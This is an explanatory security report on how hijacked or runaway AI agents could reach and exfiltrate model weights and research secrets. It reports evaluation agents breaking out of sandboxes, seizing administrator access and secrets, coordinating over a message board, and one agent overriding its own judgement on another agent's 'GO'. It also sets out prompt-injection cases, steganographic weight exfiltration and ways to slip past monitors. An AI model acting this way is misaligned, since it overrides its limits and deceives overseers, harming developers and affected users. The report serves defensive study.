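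These findings come from OpenAI, with help from outside investigators, and are the best public evidence of an outsider taking credentials from an AI developer's internal repositories. The worm needed only two employees' access, and an agent running under the same accounts could have had much the same. The worm was also more direct than a planted instruction, since its code ran as soon as it was installed and didn't depend on a model following instructions.

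Coding agents can still give such malware more places to install itself. Security Affairs' *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* reports that the worm searched more than 100 locations for credentials and installed itself in developer tools, including Claude Code, so that it would keep running. In February, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) had shown that a project's Claude Code settings could run commands and leak a developer's API key when the developer opened an untrusted repository. That attack exploited the harness directly, so the model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference.

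### What the credentials opened

None of the stolen or exposed credentials is known to have given access to weight storage. The last column of the table is an inference about what an attacker would still have needed.

| Credential | What it opened | What an attacker would still need to reach weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token of the Claude app on a public repository | The repository's code and workflow files | A way into internal systems, such as a tampered tool that staff use |
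| API key for a model | Use of the model at the owner's expense | A different credential, since the API returns outputs and not weights |
| Repository token from a CI job | Whatever the job may do in that repository | Another credential, perhaps one stored in the code |
| Cline's npm token | Releases that run on users' computers | A user whose account can read checkpoints |
| Credentials from OpenAI's repositories | Nothing further, as far as OpenAI found | Unknown, since public accounts specify only signing material |

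The credentials that can change widely used software are probably the most dangerous to an AI developer. They don't give direct access to model weights, but they let an attacker run code on other people's machines. An AI developer's engineers use coding tools all day, and a tampered release of an internal tool would run under each engineer's account. The attacker could then read any weights those accounts can access, without needing to hijack an agent again.

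The Microsoft test and Guan's Claude demonstration both ended with an API key, which is much less useful to a thief who wants model weights.

A 2025 penetration test at IBM got closer to the kind of system that holds weights. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which targeted a proprietary assistant that fixes GitHub issues. The testers put instructions in an issue where the repository's owner wouldn't see them. When the owner tagged the issue for the assistant, the assistant followed the instructions. Its harness allowed only listed commands, but some of those could start other programs, and the testers gained remote control of the container that ran the assistant.

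The container already had access to cloud object storage that held copies of other customers' repositories, so the testers didn't have to find a separate key. They worked in an isolated copy of the system, and the files were code rather than model weights. But companies can also keep model checkpoints in object storage. If an internal agent's container had the same kind of access to those checkpoints, an attacker who controlled the container could read the weights without stealing another credential.

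## From one credential to weight storage

The container in IBM's penetration test could already read the storage the testers wanted. An AI developer can avoid that mistake by giving its agents no permission to read checkpoints, but an agent may still reach them by changing or impersonating something with more access. Cline's triage agent, for example, couldn't publish software, but it shared a cache with a job that could. To find out whether an agent can reach the weights, a company therefore has to trace what the agent controls, what those things control in turn, and so on until it finds nothing new.

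### Access as a graph

A graph can represent the company's access. Its nodes are identities (employees' accounts, service accounts, agents) and systems (repositories, secret stores, servers). An arrow, called an edge, from X to Y means that whoever controls X can act as Y or change Y. If Y is a store of files or passwords, permission to read it also counts as an edge, because reading them is enough to steal them.

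An agent can reach the weights if any chain of edges leads from the agent to the checkpoint store. Finding everything within reach is a simple calculation. Start with a set *R*₀ that contains only the agent, and in each round add every node that an edge leads to from a node already in the set:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*y* : there is an edge *x* → *y* with *x* in *R*ₖ}

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing. A review of the agent's own permissions covers only the first round.

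Suppose an agent maintains a repository of small internal tools. Whenever the code changes, an automated build job tests it and publishes the result as a package for staff. The company has these edges:

1. Agent → tools repository. The agent may edit the code.
2. Tools repository → build role. The build job runs the repository's code under this service account, so anyone who can edit the code can act as the account.
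3. Build role → package registry. The job publishes the package there.
4. Build role → secret store. The job fetches its publishing password from the store.
5. Secret store → dashboard account. The store holds this account's password.
6. Secret store → checkpoint account. The store also holds a key to this account, which an evaluation job uses.
7. Checkpoint account → checkpoint store. The account may read every checkpoint.

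The agent itself has only one permission, but the calculation adds the repository in the first round, the build role in the second, the registry and the secret store in the third, the two accounts in the fourth and the checkpoint store in the fifth. Each edge exists for an ordinary reason. The weak point is the build role's access to the whole secret store, when it needs only one password. Whoever allowed this may not have known what else the store held.

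Moving the checkpoint key to a store that the build role can't read removes edge 6, so the agent can no longer reach the checkpoint account or the checkpoints.

However, the drawing is missing two edges, one from the registry to an engineer's account and another from that account to the checkpoint store. Engineers install the package on their own machines, where it runs under their accounts, and some of those accounts can read checkpoints.

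| Can the agent reach it? | Original edges | Edge 6 removed | Edge 6 removed, engineers' edges added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package registry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dashboard account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint account | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer's account | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoint store | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

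Both chains to the checkpoint store begin with edges 1 and 2, so removing either edge would have closed both chains. In general, the smallest number of edges a company must remove to close every chain equals the largest number of chains that share no edge (Menger's theorem). Here that number is one. But the agent can't do its job without edge 1, and without edge 2 the build job can't run a change until somebody else has approved it.

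In this example, the prompt injection only has to work at edge 1. Once the agent has put the attacker's code into the repository, the build job runs it without involving a model that could refuse. An attacker who needs the agent for every step is in a weaker position, because the model may refuse at any of them.

The graph contains only the edges that somebody knows about, and it doesn't show how difficult an edge is to use or how likely its use is to set off an alarm. It misses edges created by an undiscovered software flaw or by a token that someone left unnoticed in a log file. Drawing an edge for every flaw that might exist would connect nearly everything to everything else. The method works best for permissions, which a company can list and change.

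### What OpenAI's agents reached inside OpenAI

OpenAI's agents followed chains like these in July 2026. Most news coverage was about their attack on Hugging Face, but they also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI treats the internal break-in as a separate series of events that didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted for them. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that the agents advanced by combining software flaws, service accounts with too many permissions, and credentials they found (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

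The table lists what they had obtained by the end of July 19. The middle column is based partly on how such systems usually work, and the last column lists questions that OpenAI's account leaves open.

| What the agents obtained | What it allows | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to the package server | Changing software that other research jobs install | Whether any of those jobs can read checkpoints |
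| Administrator control of a compute cluster | Acting as the programs that run on the cluster | Whether any of those programs can read checkpoints |
| 956 secrets from a cloud secret store | Acting as the accounts that the secrets belong to | Which accounts most of them belong to |
| Tokens for the services that manage secrets and cloud identities, and for the CI platform | Using those services with whatever permissions the tokens carry | What those permissions were |

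According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the cluster supported the company's virtual machine environments. The agents also used the tokens to set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, potentially exposing a small part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

The secrets included master keys for the package server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that this tool had raised the alarm. An intruder might use such credentials to interfere with monitoring, although OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried.

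Two earlier episodes show how an edge can arise without an administrator creating it. Starting on July 9, agents replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with one of their own. Any job that pulled the trusted image would then have run the agents' code, much as the build job in the example runs whatever is in the repository. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did.

On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server uses to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key material in a part of the server that anyone in the environment could read, and used it to make themselves an administrator token. Anyone who holds a signing key can act as any identity the key can sign tokens for. That access lasts until the company replaces the key, because the holder can make a new token whenever one is revoked.

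The exact chain is hard to reconstruct from what OpenAI has published. In the Black Hat talk, the agents took full control of one machine, then spread to other systems and collected credentials. But OpenAI's table of events has them reading the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC, before they gained full control of the underlying machine at 15:59. Several groups of agents were active that day, so there may have been more than one route.

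Outside confirmation is limited. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that investigating the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and confirming the claims in OpenAI's report were outside its scope. US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on September 9 and asked OpenAI for documents by October 1, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

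### Whether the weights were within reach

OpenAI's technical report doesn't address whether the agents could have reached any model's weights, whether they tried, or whether they touched any. It mentions weights only in describing the response, in which the company locked down and moved the checkpoints of the model family involved and began changing their keys. A July 28 update to the first public account (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model.

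These measures don't establish whether the model's weights were exposed. OpenAI would have wanted to stop anyone from running a model that had just broken into two companies either way, and to change the keys if some of them were among the stolen secrets. OpenAI says the activity had no effect on customer data or on the function and availability of its products, but this assurance doesn't mention weights.

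The public record doesn't show whether the agents had a path to the weights. They may have had none, had one and never used it, or used one that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The last seems the least likely, because nothing suggests that the agents were seeking weights. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. But if the agents weren't seeking weights, the lack of any reported theft is weak evidence that no path existed. An outsider who had hijacked an agent to steal weights would have looked for one.

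OpenAI could probably settle most of this by running the calculation from the example. It would start from the cluster, the package server, the stolen tokens and the 956 secrets, and check whether any chain of permissions leads from them to an account that can read a checkpoint. It may have done this privately.

### Three warnings and an alert

OpenAI had several chances to notice that its agents were leaving their sandboxes. Staff saw some of the signs but didn't permanently stop the agents.

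| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a program searching the research environment for services to connect to | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
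| July 5 | After heavy agent traffic had knocked out the package server, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of identities associated with the package server | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

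The July 5 response was a real example of removing edges. OpenAI removed a credential that many research jobs had shared and blocked the flaw that the agents had used to become administrators. The agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC at the start of July 8, using a different flaw in the same server, and had a new message board running later that day. The repairs closed the chain that responders had found, but the agents could still reach a complicated server with its own internet connection.

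On July 19, monitoring raised an alert two hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until nearly three hours after the secrets were read. By then, the agents had also taken full control of a machine and created another administrator account. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its newer monitors is false. A similar rule for the July 19 alert might have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

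Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. A further problem is that responders to the June 27 alert correctly identified its cause but still let the run continue, probably because unusual network activity is easy to explain away during a test of hacking ability. Network scanning by an engineer's coding agent would be harder to explain away.

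### No outsider was involved

None of this was an indirect prompt injection, because no outsider planted text to turn the agents against OpenAI. To measure how capable the models were, OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software and had removed some of the safeguards that customers' agents run with. The models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks, and the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off.

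The agents also had a reason to look for other ways to pass. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

However, text written by other agents drew some of them off task. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had taken on assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. One agent had decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission and ran the code. Other agents read the message board and declined to take part.

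The "GO" message resembles a prompt injection in that it was text in a shared system, written by someone with no authority over the agent, and the agent followed it against its own earlier judgement. OpenAI concluded that its agents are not careful enough about whom they work with. However, these examples come from the attack on Hugging Face. The Black Hat talk describes agents using the board to share credentials and techniques during the break-in at OpenAI, but there is no published example of a message persuading a reluctant agent to join that break-in.

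### What carries over to a hijacked agent

The edges carry over most directly, because any program that reaches an overly powerful service account or a token on a disk can use it, whatever the program's purpose. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine weaknesses into "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

A hijacked agent could probably find the edges too. An outsider normally has to learn how a company's network fits together before moving through it, which takes time and risks discovery. OpenAI's agents explored the network for themselves. If a hijacked agent can do the same, an attacker could plant a goal instead of a detailed plan. AI developers also tend to run their internal agents on some of the most capable models available, which would help the attacker.

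The agents' willingness to attack is much less likely to carry over. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses in production. OpenAI reports a similar drop for Codex. In preliminary experiments, Codex's automatic review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

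These results are encouraging, but they measure how often a model goes too far on its own, not how it responds to planted text that makes each step look like part of the job. An agent can also break out of a sandbox without being given a hacking task, as OpenAI's long-running model did to submit a contest entry.

Monitoring would probably have been better as well. Before the incident, OpenAI was already using monitors that read models' reasoning on "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", but not on the evaluations where the break-in began. Monitors would have been more likely to catch a coding agent that started collecting credentials, unless it was among the agents they didn't cover.

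Scale is another difference. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on July 8, and gave some of them far more computing effort than its customers can buy. OpenAI had cleared the first message board when it rebuilt the package server, but the agents could pool new discoveries on the one they set up that day. The final moves on July 19 took a few hours, but they followed more than a week of trial and error. A single hijacked coding agent might have one session and no other agents to help it. An attacker could compensate by hijacking several agents or by planting instructions that a later session would find, but each extra agent or planted instruction would make the attack easier to notice.

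A hijacked coding agent would have the advantage of starting with more access than the evaluation agents had. Those agents began in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had taken away their shared package-server credential by July 6. An agent in an engineer's terminal begins with the engineer's access, so it may need only one or two edges to reach a checkpoint, and those edges may be permissions that the engineer uses every day. If so, the agent wouldn't need to exploit a software flaw, and its activity could look much more like ordinary work than the break-in at OpenAI did.

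## Copying the weights out and noticing it

An agent that can read a checkpoint still has to copy it somewhere the attacker can collect it. A large model's checkpoint is one of the biggest files a company owns, so the transfer takes time. A company that limits the speed of outgoing traffic can stretch the transfer from hours to months, which gives it longer to notice the theft.

### How long a copy takes

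The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

Storing each parameter less precisely makes the file smaller. Developers do this themselves to run models more cheaply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size. The table shows the effect on a model with a trillion parameters.

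| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 1 | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A thief can compress a model further than its developer would, because the compressed copy doesn't have to run and only has to be good enough to repair with some extra training after the theft. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest entries in a shared table, then encoded the remaining error the same way. After they compressed the small open model Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9% on a standard multiple-choice test, down from 56.5% before compression.

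The results for larger models are less clear. The seven-billion-parameter version fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. The paper's claim of 100-fold compression is based on Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter. The team didn't test whether the compressed model still worked, so the last row of the table is speculative.

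### Limits on outgoing traffic

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. It applies to all senders, so it can slow a hijacked agent that has a valid credential even if nobody has noticed the hijacking. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the strictest of RAND's security levels, recommends enforcing the limit in hardware so that it still holds if other defences fail.

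The limit can't apply to every transfer, because training clusters regularly exchange whole checkpoints with storage. The standard therefore advises companies to put systems that need a lot of data inside the same boundary as the weights, where the limit doesn't apply. A company may also need to copy a finished model to another data centre, which requires an exception. If an agent can start such a copy or change its destination, it can use the exception too.

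Servers also have to send answers to customers. If they send a terabyte a day, they need an average of about 93 megabits a second, which is enough to copy out a 1 TB model in a day. The standard assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls if it isn't.

Compressing the answers would allow a lower limit on outgoing data, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in 2024. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then compressed the text to about 3% of the original size, which would permit a limit roughly 30 times lower than for uncompressed text.

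In a more extreme method, a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions, and only the ten answers have to cross the boundary. On school maths problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one had got right, this corrected 23% of the answers. But the small model corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so the large model's answers added little.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists egress limits, along with two-person authorisation for some actions, among the measures the company uses to protect model weights against non-state attackers. The company said it expected to make the limits low enough that stealing weights before detection would be very difficult, even for someone who had broken deep into its systems. This suggests that the limits weren't yet that low in May 2025.

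### Weights hidden in a model's answers

An attacker who controls a server that answers customers can send the weights out in its answers. Raw numbers would be easy to spot, so the attacker would probably use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking content. A language model often has several plausible choices for the next token. The attacker's software chooses among them according to the next bits of the weight file, and an accomplice with a customer account recovers the bits from the text.

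Brown and colleagues modelled this attack on a system like GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They allowed the attacker up to 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the data carrying hidden bits. At those rates, copying out the full model would take 6,000 days, and copying out a version compressed 32-fold would take 188 days. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed version would take less than four days.

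Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed replaying some of a model's answers to detect weights hidden in them. A model's choice of token looks random but depends on a number called a seed. If the company records the seed, a trusted server can rerun the request and work out which token an uncompromised server would have sent. Small rounding differences between runs sometimes change the token, though they did so for only about 2% of tokens in the team's tests. An attacker can still hide data among those differences.

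According to the paper, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of answers from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to carry hidden data. This would slow the theft at least 200-fold, so copying out a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% later on, a large difference for a system that checks millions of tokens.

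Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that combines weak evidence from many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight the monitor sets from earlier answers. On honest traffic, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the requests and servers stay similar to those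 used to set *q*.

The team tested the monitor on four open models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and it raised no false alarms. The rule from the 2025 paper missed this attack and raised false alarms on nearly all the honest traffic. The comparison is a little unfair to that rule, because the 2025 paper didn't specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, and the team's test of it raised an alarm at the first token rated dangerous.

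An attacker who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens where an honest server might also differ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new monitor never caught this attack within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take roughly 260 trillion tokens. That is too slow for stealing weights, but a 256-bit encryption key that could open weight storage would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

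All of this research concerns servers that answer customers. Rinberg and colleagues specifically exclude an attacker who uploads the weights through a developer's laptop, which is closer to what a hijacked internal agent might do. Replaying answers wouldn't detect such an upload, but an egress limit would slow it down if the weights had to cross the boundary.

### Why a hijacked agent is hard to notice

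An attacker using a stolen password often logs in from an unfamiliar computer or at a strange time, but a hijacked agent uses its own account on its usual machine, often in a session that its user started. Moving large files may also be part of its normal work, since research agents download datasets and copy checkpoints between clusters. Odd hours and rapid file reads can reveal a compromised employee account, but both are normal for an agent.

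The amount of agent activity also makes alarms hard to investigate. Anthropic's main internal monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A rule that wrongly flagged one decision in a million would have produced about a thousand false alarms that month. A rule that flagged fewer decisions would reduce that number, but it would probably miss more thefts.

Noticing a theft helps only if somebody stops it in time. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, a thief could copy 250 GB at 100 megabits a second, which is a quarter of a 1 TB checkpoint, or two complete copies of the model if it were compressed to one bit per parameter. At 1 megabit a second, the thief could copy only 2.5 GB.

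### Signals that remain

Some actions on weight storage would still look unusual, because it has fewer legitimate uses than a code repository. The table is based on how such systems generally work, not on tests with hijacked agents.

| Signal | Why it is suspicious | How an attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| An account reads a checkpoint without a matching job | Training, evaluation and serving jobs normally leave a record | Start a job that looks like an evaluation |
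| Somebody grants new access to weight storage | Permissions change much less often than files do | Use access that already exists |
| An agent uses a decoy credential | No real task needs it | Use only credentials that belong to the task |
| A coding agent requests a token for a storage service | Most agents use the same few services every day | Hijack an agent that already works with storage |
| A machine sends data to a new address for days | Most large transfers go to known places | Use an address the agent normally contacts |

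The first signal requires the company to compare storage logs with the job scheduler's records. Each looks normal on its own, because the storage log shows a read by an authorised account and the scheduler's records contain no suspicious job. The comparison works best if every legitimate read goes through a job. If researchers can also open checkpoints directly from their own sessions, many harmless reads will have no matching job.

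A company can leave a fake key where an intruder would look for one and set an alarm to go off when anyone tries to use it. Such decoys should produce few false alarms. An alarm wouldn't prove that an attacker was involved, because an agent might try the key on its own, but the company would want to know about that too. One of Anthropic's agents, for example, went looking for other tokens after an authentication error.

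*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends related measures for protecting research, including software that learns how each account normally behaves and flags changes. It also recommends canary traps, which are pieces of false information that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere.

A company can also mark the weights so that it can trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model, enough to record where and when the company made the copy. They could still read the label after further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The company would also need the stolen weights to read the label, and it is unlikely to get them if the thief keeps them private.

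### Theft without a large transfer by the agent

A hijacked agent may be able to leak a checkpoint without sending the file. Cloud storage services often let an owner give an outside account permission to read stored files. An agent that can change those permissions could add the attacker's account with one short request. The attacker would then download the checkpoint directly from the cloud provider.

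The download would be just as large, but it might not pass through the network where the company enforces its egress limit. It could also continue after the agent's session ended. The company's best chance of noticing would be to spot the permission change, or an unfamiliar account in the storage service's access log.

An attacker might also settle for using the model without copying it. An agent that manages internal servers could give an outsider access to an unreleased model, perhaps one without the usual safeguards. Such access is less valuable than a copy because the company can cut it off once it finds out.

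### Code and research methods

A coding agent may already be able to read something worth stealing, even without access to weight storage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights". Examples include a new model architecture or a way of selecting training data. They list 44 ways to steal such insights, based on existing research and input from 20 experts. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights.

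According to the report, valuable insights aren't necessarily large, so their size doesn't reliably protect them. Even a complete training system of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, is about 2 megabytes. At 1 megabit a second, copying it out would take 16 seconds, while copying out the trillion-parameter model would take 93 days. An egress limit low enough to protect the code would stop nearly all other work.

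Insights are also harder to confine than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers. Its methods appear in code, design documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and researchers need many of these to do their jobs. The report concludes that complete isolation is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible, so it recommends dividing the work into compartments, each open only to the people who need it.

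Its five security levels are cumulative, and each adds to the protection that RAND recommends for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, controls on copying data, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
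| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Encryption between compartments, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated facilities, no staff shared between the most sensitive compartments |

Anyone with enough computing power can run a stolen model immediately, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the data, staff and computers to apply it. For a rival developer, the method could be worth more than a single model because it can improve every model they train afterwards.

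The experts worried most about people, including employees who let secrets slip in conversation. But the report also lists coding assistants as a way for insights to leak. It warns that an assistant with broad access to a company's code might show employees material they aren't allowed to see. A hijacked agent with the same access could send that material to an outsider.

Hacktron's researchers needed only an OpenAI employee's AI account to read files in a repository that reportedly held algorithmic secrets. Restricting access by project would limit the loss to the projects open to that employee, unless the agent had broader access of its own. Banning externally hosted coding assistants wouldn't prevent this kind of theft, because an agent on the company's own servers can also follow planted instructions.

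## Sandboxes, approvals and limits on data flow

AI developers cannot count on their models to ignore every planted instruction, so they also have to limit what an agent can do after its model follows one. Some limits are fixed rules that hold whatever the model writes, such as a ban on opening a certain folder. Others depend on a person or a second model to judge each action, and either can make mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining fixed rules with model-based checks, because fixed rules alone may leave an agent too restricted to be useful.

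The limits matter more as agents get more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company wrote that month that it would have refused to do so a year earlier.

### What a sandbox restricts

In many sandboxes, the operating system checks a program's every attempt to open a file or a network connection against a set of rules. The same rules apply to any other program that it starts. By itself, a harness can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that it can't observe what the resulting program does. IBM's testers exploited this gap by using permitted commands to start other programs.

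The table lists NVIDIA's main restrictions. Some of the costs are inferences from how such systems usually work.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections only to approved addresses | Sending files to an attacker's server, or giving the attacker remote control | Somebody has to approve each new address |
| No writing outside the project folder | Changing files that run automatically when the user next opens a terminal | Tasks that touch other folders stop and ask |
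| No changes to the agent's configuration files | Planting instructions or commands for later sessions | The user has to edit these files by hand |
| No reading outside the project folder | Finding login keys and other credentials | The user has to list exceptions for files the task needs |
| A separate virtual machine | Escaping through a flaw in the core of the user's operating system | A slower start, and more that can break |
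| Supplying credentials without showing them to the agent | Copying the credentials | Extra setup for each service |

NVIDIA considers the first three mandatory and only recommends the rest. It would not let the agent change its configuration files even with the user's approval, because commands in those files often run outside the sandbox.

An AI developer has good reason to make the rule on reading mandatory too. Even if an agent can't contact the outside world, it can read a credential and use it on any internal system the network rules let it contact. A hijacked agent could therefore move closer to weight storage without breaking the rule on outside connections.

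Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. According to Anthropic, it cut approval requests by 84% by letting the agent do more work without asking. When a task needs the network or another part of the machine, the user has to configure an exception or let the command run outside the sandbox.

These limits can't depend on the model's judgement, as Anthropic's phishing exercise shows. In that exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials because its own user asked it to. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

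### How Anthropic's containment failed

Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so commands in those settings could run without the user's consent. Anthropic received three reports of flaws at this stage between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the settings.

A different failure affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that had access only to the folder its user had chosen. The machine could connect to only a few outside addresses, including Anthropic's own, which Cowork needs. A malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address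 was approved.

Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It also now treats adding an address to an approved list as granting the use of every function available there. The same reasoning applies inside an AI developer's network. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents, for example, got out through the package server they were allowed to contact.

Even a strict rule about which web addresses an agent may open can leave a way to leak small amounts of data. Willison describes an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's chat product. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out details about its user by following them. This left the user's name, home city and employer in the site's records. Anthropic has since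 stopped Claude from following such links. A channel that carries one character per request is far too slow for copying weights, but it could leak a 40-character key in 40 requests.

In Anthropic's experience, the standard sandboxing software held up, but the parts Anthropic had written itself failed. AI developers therefore have reason to be careful with custom internal harnesses, which fewer outsiders have had a chance to attack.

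Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. The security software that companies often run on employees' computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that puts its agents in virtual machines would need to build monitoring into those machines, or it might contain an attack without noticing it.

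### Why people stop reading approval requests

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests in an earlier count and 97% in the one it published in August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when a question seems worth reading.

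In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an engineer with real credentials at stake might be more careful. The decline over a session still weakens approvals as a defence against planted text, which an agent may not read until hours into its work.

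Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything.

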